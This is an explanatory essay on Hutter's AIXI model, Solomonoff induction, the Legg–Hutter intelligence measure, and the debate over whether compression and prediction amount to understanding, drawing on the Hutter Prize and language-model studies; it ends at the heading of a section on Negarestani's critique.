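# Is AIXI's account of insight as universal induction too simple for general intelligence?

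## What AIXI is and what it counts as insight

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that tries to collect as much reward as it can in a world it does not know beforehand. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000 and devoted a book to it in 2005. It combines decision theory, which specifies the best action for an agent that knows the relevant probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which supplies probabilities when they are unknown. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for Solomonoff's part of the model. In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, then his doctoral student, used the model to derive a numerical measure of intelligence that applies to any agent.

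No program can compute AIXI, so nobody can build it. Researchers use it as a standard for what the best possible general learner would do with unlimited computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the upper limit of machine intelligence, and calls the uncomputability of both the agent and the measure "the big crux". An AIXI agent learns about its world by finding short programs that predict it, and nothing else in the model corresponds to understanding. Critics argue that, apart from the problem of computability, general intelligence needs more than this.

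### The agent and its environment

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and its environment as two machines that take turns. In each cycle, the agent produces an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image or an opponent's chess move, and a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. The environment is a program whose inner workings the agent cannot see. Its output may depend on anything in the history, however far back, whereas many machine learning methods assume that the present situation contains everything relevant.

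Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, describes a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show before they settle, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which comes up half the time. A player who does not know whether the coins are fair has to learn this from the tosses while playing for money, just as AIXI always has to learn about its environment while acting for reward.

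"As much reward as possible" is only definite over a set period. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle with one that earns 0.1 per cycle for ninety cycles, while it searches for the best method, and 1 per cycle after that. After 100 cycles the first has 50 and the second 19, but after 1,000 cycles the first has 500 and the second 919. AIXI therefore needs a horizon, a last cycle whose reward still counts, and Hutter regards the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. Making it infinite does not work in general. Hutter imagines an agent that earns nothing while it works but can take a rewarding holiday whose length is the square of the time worked. An agent with endless time always gains by working a little longer first, so it never takes the holiday and never earns any reward.

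### Programs, complexity and the universal prior

AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are programs, and it measures their simplicity by their length. The length depends on the language, so the theory fixes one: a universal Turing machine, written $U$, which can run any program. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would do as well. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$:

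$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $p$ is a program and $\ell(p)$ is its length. Bédard (2025) recounts in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently between 1964 and 1966. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A string without any pattern has no description much shorter than itself. Most strings are like this. Bédard shows that fewer than a quarter of the strings of a given length can be compressed by more than two bits. Since few long strings have short programs, finding a short program for one is some reason to take the program seriously as an explanation. Changing $U$ shifts every complexity by at most a constant, though that constant can be large.

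Solomonoff turned complexity into probability. Suppose that coin flips supply the program for $U$, bit by bit. The universal prior of $x$ is the probability that the output then begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star means that anything may follow $x$. A program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the probability. (Each program has to mark its own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. Otherwise the sum could be infinite.) Legg compares a one-line program that prints 1 forever with a program for the digits of π, which would be at least ten times as long and therefore far less probable.

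The prior combines two old maxims about explanation. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the facts, and every program that fits the data keeps some probability. Ockham's razor favours the simplest hypothesis that fits, and the shortest program that fits gets the largest share. Legg illustrates the razor with the series 1, 3, 5, 7. The odd numbers fit and give 9 as the next term, but the formula $2n-1+(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$ fits equally well and gives 33. Few people would bet on 33, although the data give no reason to prefer 9.

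Sources that involve chance need a slightly different version, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. It replaces single programs by probability distributions:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x)$$

Each $\nu$ is one hypothesis about how the data arise, $\nu(x)$ is the probability it assigns to data that begin with $x$, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. Legg notes that $M$ and $\xi$ never differ by more than a constant factor, and researchers use them interchangeably.

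Bayes' rule then does the learning. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$ it reads

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the probability it gave to the data, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one. Legg applies this rule to a coin that may be double-headed, double-tailed or fair, each starting with probability 1/3. Four heads in a row rule out the double-tailed coin. A fair coin would produce them with probability 1/16 and a double-headed one with certainty, so the probabilities become 1/17 for fair and 16/17 for double-headed. To predict the fifth toss, a Bayesian averages the predictions of both coins, weighted by these probabilities, instead of using only the more likely coin. The probability of another head is then 33/34. A predictor that averages in this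 way is a mixture predictor, and Solomonoff induction is the mixture predictor that starts from the universal prior.

### A worked example

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101 and we consider only two programs. The first is 10 bits long and means "repeat 01". The second is 16 bits long and means "repeat 01 five times, then print 1 forever". These lengths are invented for the example, since real ones depend on $U$. Both programs print the ten observed symbols, so both give the data probability 1, and by Bayes' rule their posterior odds equal their prior odds, $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-16}$, or 64 to 1. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is therefore 64/65, about 98.5 per cent.

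All of that confidence comes from the six-bit difference in length. The first ten symbols don't favor either program, but the eleventh eliminates the longer one if it is a 0 and the shorter one if it is a 1. Log loss, the usual penalty in this field, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The predictor's loss is about 0.02 bits if the symbol is a 0. If it is a 1, the loss is about 6.02 bits, almost exactly the extra length of the program that turned out to be right.

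With the full universal prior, the calculation would include every other program that prints 0101010101 and then does something else. There are infinitely many of them, and nobody can add up their shares exactly.

### Solomonoff's error bound

The case for the universal prior rests largely on a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Let $\mu$ be the true source of the data. At step $t$, the predictor gives some probability to the next bit being 0, and $\mu$ gives another. Let $S_t$ be the square of the gap between them, averaged over the sequences that $\mu$ might have produced. If $\mu$ is computable, then

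$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} S_t \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

Legg gives the bound in this form, and Hutter states it up to an additive constant. The left side sums the errors over an endless future, and the right side is finite, so the predictions must approach the true probabilities. The factor $\frac{\ln 2}{2}$ is about 0.35, so for a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the errors add up to at most about 35. The expected number of predictions that are off by ten percentage points or more is then at most about 3,500, even though the predictor isn't told what kind of source it faces.

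The proof shows why the bound depends on program length. For any predictor of this type, the total squared error is at most half the expected value of $\ln(\mu(x)/\xi(x))$, a measure of how far the predictor's probabilities fall below the true ones. The mixture $\xi$ contains $\mu$ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so $\xi(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$. The logarithm is therefore at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, and half of that is the bound. A source with a short description has a large weight in the mixture, so the predictor can learn it with little total error.

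Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives a companion result for log loss that holds for every sequence, not only on average. The mixture predictor's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most the negative logarithm of that predictor's starting weight. In the 0101 example, the longer program starts with weight 1/65, so the mixture can lose at most 6.02 bits more than that program. If the longer program is the true one, the mixture loses exactly this much, all on the eleventh symbol.

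The example also shows that both guarantees limit the total error but not when it occurs. A program that repeats 01 half a million times before switching to 1 needs roughly 17 more bits than one that repeats it five times, because the count is a longer number. A predictor facing that source would be right a million times, without becoming less certain, and then be wrong. This is consistent with the theorems, since one large error in a million steps hardly adds to the total.

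### The action formula

A predictor has no influence on what comes next and an agent does. Hutter's step was to let the programs read the agent's actions, and to put the universal prior in the place where decision theory expects the true probabilities. With $a$ for actions, $o$ for observations and $r$ for rewards, AIXI's action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

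The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program that could be the environment, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight under the universal prior.
- The condition under the last sum admits only programs that, when $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$. The entries before cycle $k$ are the agent's real history. A program that would have printed a different past drops out, and this is all the learning there is.
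- $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ is the total reward along one imagined future, from the present cycle $k$ to the horizon $m$.
- Each $\sum_{o\,r}$ adds up the possible answers of the environment, weighted by the programs that predict them. The agent does not control these answers, so it takes an average.
- Each $\max_a$ picks the best action in a later cycle. The agent will control that action, and will choose it after seeing what came before, which is why maxima and sums alternate in order of time.
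- $\arg\max_{a_k}$ returns the action that leads to the highest value, and the agent performs it. In the next cycle the whole calculation starts again with a longer history.

Dividing each weight by the combined weight of the surviving programs would turn the weights into probabilities, but Hutter omits this step because it would not change which action is best. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI equivalently as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, the single imaginary environment formed by averaging all the candidates by their weights.

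In the 0101 example, suppose the agent's action is a guess at the next symbol, with reward 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing 0 has an expected reward of 64/65 and guessing 1 has 1/65, so the agent guesses 0. Looking further ahead doesn't change this choice, because the guess doesn't affect the sequence and the reward reveals the true symbol either way. The agent will therefore be right every time from the twelfth symbol on. Now suppose that, for this one guess, the reward for a correct 1 is 100 and the reward for a correct 0 is still 1. The expected reward is then 100/65 for guessing 1 and 64/65 for guessing 0, so the agent guesses 1, although it still believes at 64 to 1 that the next symbol is 0. AIXI's beliefs and goals are separate parts of the formula, and whatever insight the agent has belongs to the beliefs.

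Often, though, an action also brings information, and then the long horizon matters. In Hutter's example, an agent has two options, each with an unknown fixed cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. It tries the first option, which costs 2. The second has an expected cost of 2.5, so an agent that looks only one step ahead repeats the first option forever. An agent that looks further ahead considers that the second option might cost 1 in every later round. Trying it once lowers the expected total cost if more than three rounds remain. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because its formula already accounts for what a trial would reveal.

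The guarantee for prediction does not carry over to action. Legg retells Hutter's example of two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful reward forever, the other to none, and the agent cannot go back. A policy that picks the right door would pick the wrong one if the doors were swapped, so no agent can do well in both worlds. In another of Legg's examples, one button among $N$ gives a reward and the rest do nothing. Describing the right button takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, but the number of presses needed to find it grows in proportion to $N$. With 20 bits of complexity, Solomonoff's predictor would have a lifetime error of at most 7, while the agent might have to try a million buttons.

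Even pure guessing games are harder for AIXI than for Solomonoff's predictor, because AIXI's prior includes environments in which the guesses influence the sequence. For a computable sequence of complexity $K$, Hutter could prove only that the number of wrong guesses stays below a multiple of $2^K$, though he suspected that a bound proportional to $K$ also holds. His general results about AIXI are more modest and don't bound how quickly it learns. He proved that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also proved that if some agent can learn to act optimally throughout a class of environments, then the version of AIXI that mixes over that class also does so in the long run.

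No real machine can compute any of this. We can never be sure that a search has found the shortest program that prints $x$, because a shorter candidate may still be running. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes Solomonoff induction as an idealisation of learning with unbounded computation. AIXI is even further from being computable than its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a program can approach the universal mixture from below, but can't approach the agent this way.

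### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others and looked for their common core. Legg's thesis condenses it to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version gives a policy $\pi$ the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

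$E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment, again halved for every extra bit of $K(\mu)$. An agent scores well if it does well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones.

AIXI, adapted to the same limit on reward, has the highest possible score by definition, because it maximises expected reward under the universal prior and the score is that expected reward. The result is therefore not independent evidence of AIXI's intelligence. The measure is more informative about other agents, though some of its results are odd. In Legg's example, an agent that can learn to predict only 0000… and 1111… scores higher than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because the first agent's two environments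 have very short programs and chess does not. Legg concedes that this is counter-intuitive, but replies that it happens only with extremely specialised machines, since any person who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros.

The preference for simple explanations has a precedent in intelligence testing. Legg and Hutter point to Raven's progressive matrices, a test in which the subject continues a series of shapes. In each problem, the correct answer follows from the simplest pattern that explains the series. People therefore score well by judging the complexity of rival explanations, a skill that the universal prior formalizes.

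### What counts as insight

The theory does not define "insight". Hutter's opening list of the faces of intelligence includes creativity, pattern recognition, analogy and knowledge, but not insight or understanding. He proposes to treat most or all of the listed faculties as ways of maximising some utility. The dispute is about a notion implicit in the formulas, that understanding a source means putting high probability on short programs that reproduce its data. In the 0101 example, the agent's grasp of the alternation is measured by the probability it gives the alternating program, which is 64/65. An agent that gave the two programs equal odds would know as much about the ten symbols seen so far but would lack the insight.

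Hutter comes close to saying this. He describes induction as "finding rules in (past) data" and using them to guess future data. When the universal prior has seen the first few digits of a computable sequence such as π and predicts the next one with high probability, he writes that it "recognizes the structure of the sequence". Here, recognising structure is the same as predicting well. Legg calls inductive inference "a key process by which we try to understand the universe", but shortly afterwards he treats understanding the observations and predicting new ones as two goals, which people often have together. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) lists the use of "simple" reasoning as a key property of AIXI and formally defines "simple" as minimising $K$, which describes good reasoning but does not define understanding.

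In one passage, however, Hutter counts it as an advantage of his approach that it predicts without first learning a model from the data. Solomonoff's predictor averages over all the programs consistent with the data so far instead of settling on one, and its only output is a probability for the next symbol. Anyone who says that the predictor has understood a source is interpreting the weights in this average as a state of knowledge. This interpretation is natural, and both supporters and critics of the account of insight as universal induction need it, but Hutter's mathematics doesn't depend on it.

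The bluntest statements come from the neighbouring field of data compression. A program that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, because it can give likely symbols short codes. Hutter sponsors a prize for compressing a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia because compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures" (Hutter Prize, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*). Mahoney, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that finishing the sentence "Roses are" takes the same kind of knowledge about the world as answering what roses are. He later credited Hutter with proving that finding a rational agent's optimal behaviour "is equivalent to compressing its observations", in a passage that Bowery (2006) quotes in *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*. That overstates the result. Hutter writes that active systems such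 as game players "cannot be reduced to induction systems", and his formula needs rewards and a search through future actions as well as the compressed past. Mahoney's phrase is fair if it is limited to the claim that AIXI's knowledge of its world consists in compression.

Insight in this sense can also be mistaken. Legg describes a game in which a questioner lays out twenty banknotes and asks about each one, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player says yes, but in that round the questioner shoots whoever says it. A player too dull to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg concludes that yes was still the intelligent answer, and that using Occam's razor correctly can show more intelligence than succeeding does. Like the 16-bit program in the 0101 example, the game follows a regular pattern with an exception that no earlier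 observation reveals. If the 16-bit program is the true source, an agent that gives odds of 64 to 1 against it has reasoned exactly as AIXI prescribes and still put nearly all its probability on the wrong explanation.

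## The view that universal induction is all the understanding an agent needs

Hutter, Legg and their co-authors accept that AIXI can be confidently wrong, as in the banknote game, but they hold that an agent with the same evidence would have had no better reason to choose otherwise. In their view, an agent with perfect universal induction needs no separate faculty of understanding. Hutter makes the strongest version of this claim in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), where he writes that joining Solomonoff's prior to decision theory solves all the conceptual problems of AI and leaves "only" computational ones. He admits in the same article that AIXI still lacks a convincing notion of optimality.

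### Why nothing should be missing

The argument starts from the range of hypotheses AIXI considers. People make sense of the world with concepts such as a solid object, a debt or another person's false belief. If a computer could simulate what a concept describes, some of AIXI's programs already contain that concept. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose fourteen authors include Hutter and Legg, states the underlying assumption that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. Under that assumption, AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that change over time and worlds with people in them. The report names Roger Penrose as a dissenter because he has proposed that consciousness may depend on uncomputable physics.

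A concept will gain weight as data come in if its improvement to prediction outweighs the length of its description. On this view, an agent loses nothing by lacking a concept that makes no difference to any prediction. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) therefore gives AIXI no list of the kinds of things that exist. Any such list is implicit in the short programs the agent comes to favour.

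Solomonoff's error bound also limits the error that can come from having to discover a concept. Suppose a rival predictor has a built-in concept that Solomonoff's predictor lacks, and defining it takes 1,000 bits. The definition adds at most roughly 1,000 bits to the description of the true source, so the bound on total squared error over an endless future rises by at most about 350. The bound applies to prediction, however, and AIXI has no comparable guarantee when it acts.

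On this view, planning covers the rest. AIXI searches every sequence of actions and responses up to its horizon, so once it has the right model of a game or a machine, it finds the best action. Other abilities then follow as means to reward, and Hutter goes through a long list of them in the 2012 article. AIXI has perfect memory because it keeps its entire history, and its knowledge consists of short programs. It has no built-in logic, but Hutter treats deduction as the limiting case of induction in which probabilities come extremely close to 0 or 1, and he expects AIXI to learn logical reasoning if that helps it collect reward. Creative people often do better than unimaginative ones, so an agent driven entirely by success should be highly creative.

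Hutter adds that nobody has yet proved this last claim or even given an example of it, and that the same is true of most of the list. He is too modest in one respect. AIXI by definition maximises expected reward under the universal prior, so it behaves creatively if doing so raises that reward. The open questions are which abilities raise it and how much experience the agent needs before they appear.

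### Four kinds of problem, one agent

In his 2003 article, Hutter tries to make the claim of generality concrete by rewriting four kinds of problem that researchers usually treat separately as environments. He first checks that an informed agent, which knows the true probabilities of its environment, acts as the standard solution prescribes. He then replaces that knowledge with the universal prior, which gives AIXI, and examines how the agent behaves.

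Sequence prediction, the guessing game in the 0101 example, is the simplest. The informed agent guesses the most probable symbol, and no predictor can expect fewer errors. Hutter's limit for AIXI, about $2^K$ errors, is so weak because his reasoning guarantees only that each wrong guess eliminates at least one program of length $K$ or less, and there are about $2^K$ of them. In Solomonoff's setting each error eliminates half of the programs by weight, so about $K$ errors are enough.

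In a game such as chess, the action is the agent's move and the observation is the opponent's reply. The reward stays at zero until the end, when it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The standard solution is the minimax strategy, which assumes that the opponent always finds the reply that is worst for the agent:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \min_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_n} \min_{o_n} V(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_n o_n)$$

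Here $V$ is the result of the game and $n$ is the number of rounds. The formula resembles AIXI's but has minima where AIXI's has sums. If the opponent plays this way, the informed agent gives probability 1 to the worst reply. Each sum then reduces to a single term, and the two formulas give the same move.

AIXI has to learn the rules of chess from its results over many games, and Hutter sketches how it might do so. If an illegal move loses at once, the agent soon finds out which moves are legal. It then learns to avoid lost positions and the positions that lead to them, until it can hold out for twenty, thirty or forty moves against a master. By then it wins an occasional game by luck, or guesses from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent will be rewarded. Once it has the complete rules, it works out that minimax is best and beats every grandmaster. Against a weaker opponent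 it does better than minimax, because it can learn that player's habitual errors. Hutter calls this discussion "rather informal", and he gives no figure for the number of games.

Function minimisation covers problems of design. The agent proposes a candidate, such as a way of building a car or a molecule that should taste of strawberries. The environment returns a cost, and the reward is minus that cost. The agent that kept choosing the option with cost 2, without ever trying the other, comes from this part of Hutter's article. He proved that a universal agent built for such problems tries every candidate if there are finitely many and the horizon is long enough, but he had no rigorous result on how good its guesses are. He also concedes that AIXI is "overkill" for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of towns. Anyone can calculate the length of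 a given route, so the only difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find the shortest, and AIXI is assumed to have unlimited computation.

Learning from examples bears most directly on insight, because the agent learns information before it needs it. In each cycle, a teacher presents either an object with its name or an object with a question mark. The agent answers and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 objects and the teacher has picked a name for each at random from 1,024 possibilities. Each name then takes 10 bits to encode, and the whole vocabulary takes 1,000 bits.

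An agent that sees only question marks has to guess, and on average it needs about 512 guesses to find the name of one object and about 51,000 to find them all. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and most early rewards are 0 and carry far less.

Now suppose that the agent has seen every object ten times together with its name. A program that spells out the name each time uses 10,000 bits for names, while one that stores the vocabulary once and looks the names up uses about 1,000. If the two are otherwise equally long, the universal prior gives the second $2^{9000}$ times as much weight. The agent therefore puts nearly all its probability on programs that contain the vocabulary, without having needed rewards to learn it. It still has to learn to answer a question mark with the missing name. But a program that can already reproduce the examples needs only a short extension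 to do this, and the extension's length does not depend on the size of the vocabulary, so the rewards have to supply only those few bits.

Hutter concludes that AIXI learns to benefit from a teacher without being designed to. In this example, the agent gains its insight into the vocabulary by compressing what it sees, and learns from reward only what to use that insight for. The argument is again a sketch. Hutter assumes that the agent's own answers do not interfere, and he expects near-optimal behaviour only under further conditions on the environment.

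Hutter takes the four cases to show that AIXI "does not lack any important known property of intelligence". The cases do show that the reward framework is general enough to express very different problems. The results for the informed agent are solid but easy to obtain, since an unlimited search finds the best action in any known environment. The agent needs understanding when it has to find out what kind of environment it is in, and for that situation Hutter mostly reports what he expects.

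### The merit of a one-line definition

AIXI's formula fits on one line, which many people would count against it as an account of something as varied as intelligence. Hutter replies that simple rules often have complicated results. Repeating $z \to z^2 + c$ produces endlessly detailed fractals, and the laws of quantum electrodynamics give rise to all of chemistry. He grants that a model of human intelligence will probably be messy, but sees no reason why ideal rational behaviour should be. The comparison shows that a short definition of intelligence could be correct, but it doesn't support AIXI's definition over another short one.

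Hutter's other reasons are practical. In *Marcus Hutter*, a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he complains that researchers propose tens of incomplete frameworks every year, and that the missing pieces usually turn out to be the difficult ones. AIXI is complete, so people can prove things about it. A researcher who does not know how to evaluate a system, or how to stop it from fitting noise, can also look at what AIXI does and borrow part of it. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, offers no such help to someone building the machine.

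His model for this is again minimax. The rule for perfect chess is short but useless as a program, so practical chess programs approximate it by stopping the search early and estimating the value of positions. Hutter wants AIXI to play the same role for intelligence in general, leaving all the difficulty to the approximation. But the chess example also supports an objection to his view. *From AGI to ASI* says that adding computing power to a naive search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and that the advances came from better priors, heuristics and shortcuts. Many people would say that a player's understanding of chess consists of exactly these things, which minimax lacks.

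### Compression as understanding

In the interview Hutter also states this account of insight more directly than anywhere in his mathematics: "I don't see any difference between compression, understanding and prediction." He is talking about science, except for designing experiments, which involves deciding what data to collect. Once the data are collected, understanding them means finding a short description. Elaborate models can "explain everything but predict nothing", whereas simple ones tend to predict well.

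The link between compression and prediction is exact. As He (2026) explains in *tufazip*, a predictor that gives probability $p$ to the next piece of a text allows a compressor to store that piece in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so doubling the probability saves one bit. Arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal, so a predictor's total log loss on a text is essentially the length of the compressed text. That length leaves out the predictor, which the recipient also needs to unpack the file, whereas Kolmogorov complexity includes it.

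The Hutter Prize also scores total size, adding the size of the compressed gigabyte of Wikipedia text to the size of the program that unpacks it. Hutter describes the prize as a community project to approximate the Kolmogorov complexity of real text. He argues that Wikipedia is a good snapshot of human knowledge, so the ultimate compressor would have to "understand" all of that knowledge (the quotation marks are his).

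In June 2026, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix, beating Orav's previous record by 1.59 per cent and earning 7,950 euros. Since 2019, four winning entries have together reduced the compressed size by about 5 per cent. Entries must finish within 50 hours, use less than 10 gigabytes of memory and run without graphics processors (Fraser, 2026, *The Hutter Prize*).

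Without such limits, the program tufazip compresses the same gigabyte further, to 105,388,353 bytes, for a separate benchmark that Mahoney runs. Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer*, reports that it needs two Nvidia B200 processors and about a week. Its only predictor is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with 163 million adjustable numbers, or weights. At two bytes each, the weights alone would take up 326 megabytes, three times the size of the whole result. Tufazip instead includes only a small pretrained network of 4.33 megabytes and trains the transformer as it processes the text. The unpacking program repeats the same training and arrives at the same weights, so they don't have to be stored. Most of the compressed file therefore records what the network failed to predict.

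### Evidence from language models

Two studies from 2024 examined the link in trained language models. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues combined such models with arithmetic coding to compress data. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, compressed small patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, against 58.5 per cent for PNG, a standard image format. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. Memorised English phrases would be of little use for either task, so the model must have picked up regularities in the new data as it went along. But these figures exclude the model's own size. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the study's datasets were about one gigabyte each, so the model and the compressed data together take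 up far more space than the original data.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues measured how many bits per character each of 31 public language models needed to compress recently collected text. They compared this with each model's average score on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, programming and mathematical reasoning. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was almost a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95.

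This is good evidence that prediction and ability go together in language models, but weaker evidence for Hutter's claim that they are identical. The 31 models were similar in design, and the larger or better-trained ones would probably do better on both measures. Huang and colleagues also didn't count the models' size, so their result concerns accurate prediction and provides little evidence about short programs.

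The 2026 work with tufazip does count the program, and it shows that a general learner that starts with very little can compete with compressors that specialists have refined for two decades. Tufazip ranked second on Mahoney's benchmark when He submitted it in September. By November, according to Downing, a dozen hybrid compressors could beat its score, though none relied on a neural network alone. Compressing a single file is a limited measure of intelligence, according to He, who did not test whether tufazip can do anything else.

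According to results from 2023 and 2026 cited in *From AGI to ASI*, most of AIXI's work could in principle move from the planner into the predictor. The paper also describes language model pretraining as a limited approximation of universal compression. Both points would make good prediction an even larger part of intelligence than Hutter's original formula suggests.

### AIXI as the upper limit

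The same report places AIXI at the top of a scale that is, at least in principle, Legg–Hutter intelligence. In the report, "AGI" means a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. "ASI", or superintelligence, means a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually everything. The report's example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years. AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, which better and better machines could approach without ever reaching.

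*From AGI to ASI* qualifies this ranking. AIXI is a learning method, so the fair comparison is with a network design and its training procedure. A language model already trained on much of the internet would have to be compared with an AIXI that had received the same data. Even then, a specialised method may do better on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI is certain to do better only as the set of tasks grows towards all computable ones.

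The authors concede several shortcomings. Practical algorithms that scale up have been hard to find, and the theory has not been the main force behind modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not tell an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine. AIXI also considers only computable environments, and it is not computable itself, so it cannot represent itself or another AIXI as part of the world. The authors say a 2025 extension of the theory has addressed this problem. An average over all computable worlds may also be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. Restricting the set of worlds would require strong assumptions. Choosing a different universal Turing machine would change the worlds' weights less drastically, and the authors accept that this choice may matter in practice. To address this, they propose training on as much data from interesting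 sources as possible.

These concessions concern computation, the agent's place in the world and the weights of the hypotheses, so a defender can accept all of them and still hold that understanding is induction. The report comes closest to questioning that view when it relays an argument by N. Lawrence. Humans take in and pass on information slowly compared with how much they can process internally, and Lawrence thinks this forces them to form deep models and layers of abstraction. A machine that can absorb data much faster may never need such abstractions, and so may never acquire them. The report responds that models trained on human data seem to reason with human abstractions at least to some degree, and leaves open whether that is enough.

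### Can a system predict well and grasp nothing?

Lawrence's worry is a mild form of an older objection, that a system could compress or predict very well without understanding anything. A good test case is gzip, an ordinary file compressor that replaces repeated strings with references to where they occurred in the last 32 kilobytes. Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, loaded it with Shakespeare and had it continue a speech by choosing whatever compressed best. The output had speakers' names and line breaks in the right places, and lines such as "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel". The program contains an implicit predictor of Shakespeare, but hardly anyone would say that it understands him.

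A defender of Hutter's view can agree, because on this view understanding comes in degrees and gzip has very little of it. An ordinary zip file of the prize's gigabyte takes up about 300 megabytes, nearly three times the record. A compressor can get that far by copying repeated strings. To go further, it has to exploit grammar, and then facts and relations between topics, since these also make the next word easier to predict. Memorizing the text does not help, because a program that contains the text is as long as the text. This is a strong reply to anyone who imagines a perfect predictor as a giant table of answers, since such a table would not compress the text and could not answer new questions.

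The reply works less well for the prize itself. Under the Hutter Prize rules, entries need not be general-purpose and may be tuned to this one file. A better score may therefore come from a more intelligent compressor, or only from one that fits this text more closely. The changes listed for *fx2-cmix* include some language processing, but also a new order for the articles. A more recent submission, *cmix-obias*, combines fifteen speed optimisations with a small correction network trained in advance. If a programmer shrinks the file by reordering the articles, having noticed that related ones compress better side by side, at least part of the insight is the programmer's.

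New data would remove this difficulty, which is why Huang and colleagues used recent text. AIXI always faces new data because it has to assign probabilities to each observation before it arrives. If a system passed every such test, including questions about why things happen and what would happen if they were different, Hutter would say that it had nothing left to understand. He also does not consider it a big problem that a machine might pass the Turing test by faking intelligence. Evidence from compression could not then settle the matter, because the remaining critics hold that explaining something differs from predicting it, however good the predictions are.

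## The view that understanding is more than induction and compression

Philosophers who separate explaining from predicting often begin with David Hume, who argued that past experience gives us no logical reason to expect the future to resemble it. Reza Negarestani's *Three Nightmares of the Inductive Mind* (Glass Bead, 2017) uses Hume's problem to argue against the idea that prediction alone could make a machine generally intelligent. Its targets include Solomonoff's predictor and Hutter's "equation of compression with general intelligence". Negarestani denies that any one method of inference could replace all the others, but he doesn't rule out intelligent machines.

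### Negarestani's argument

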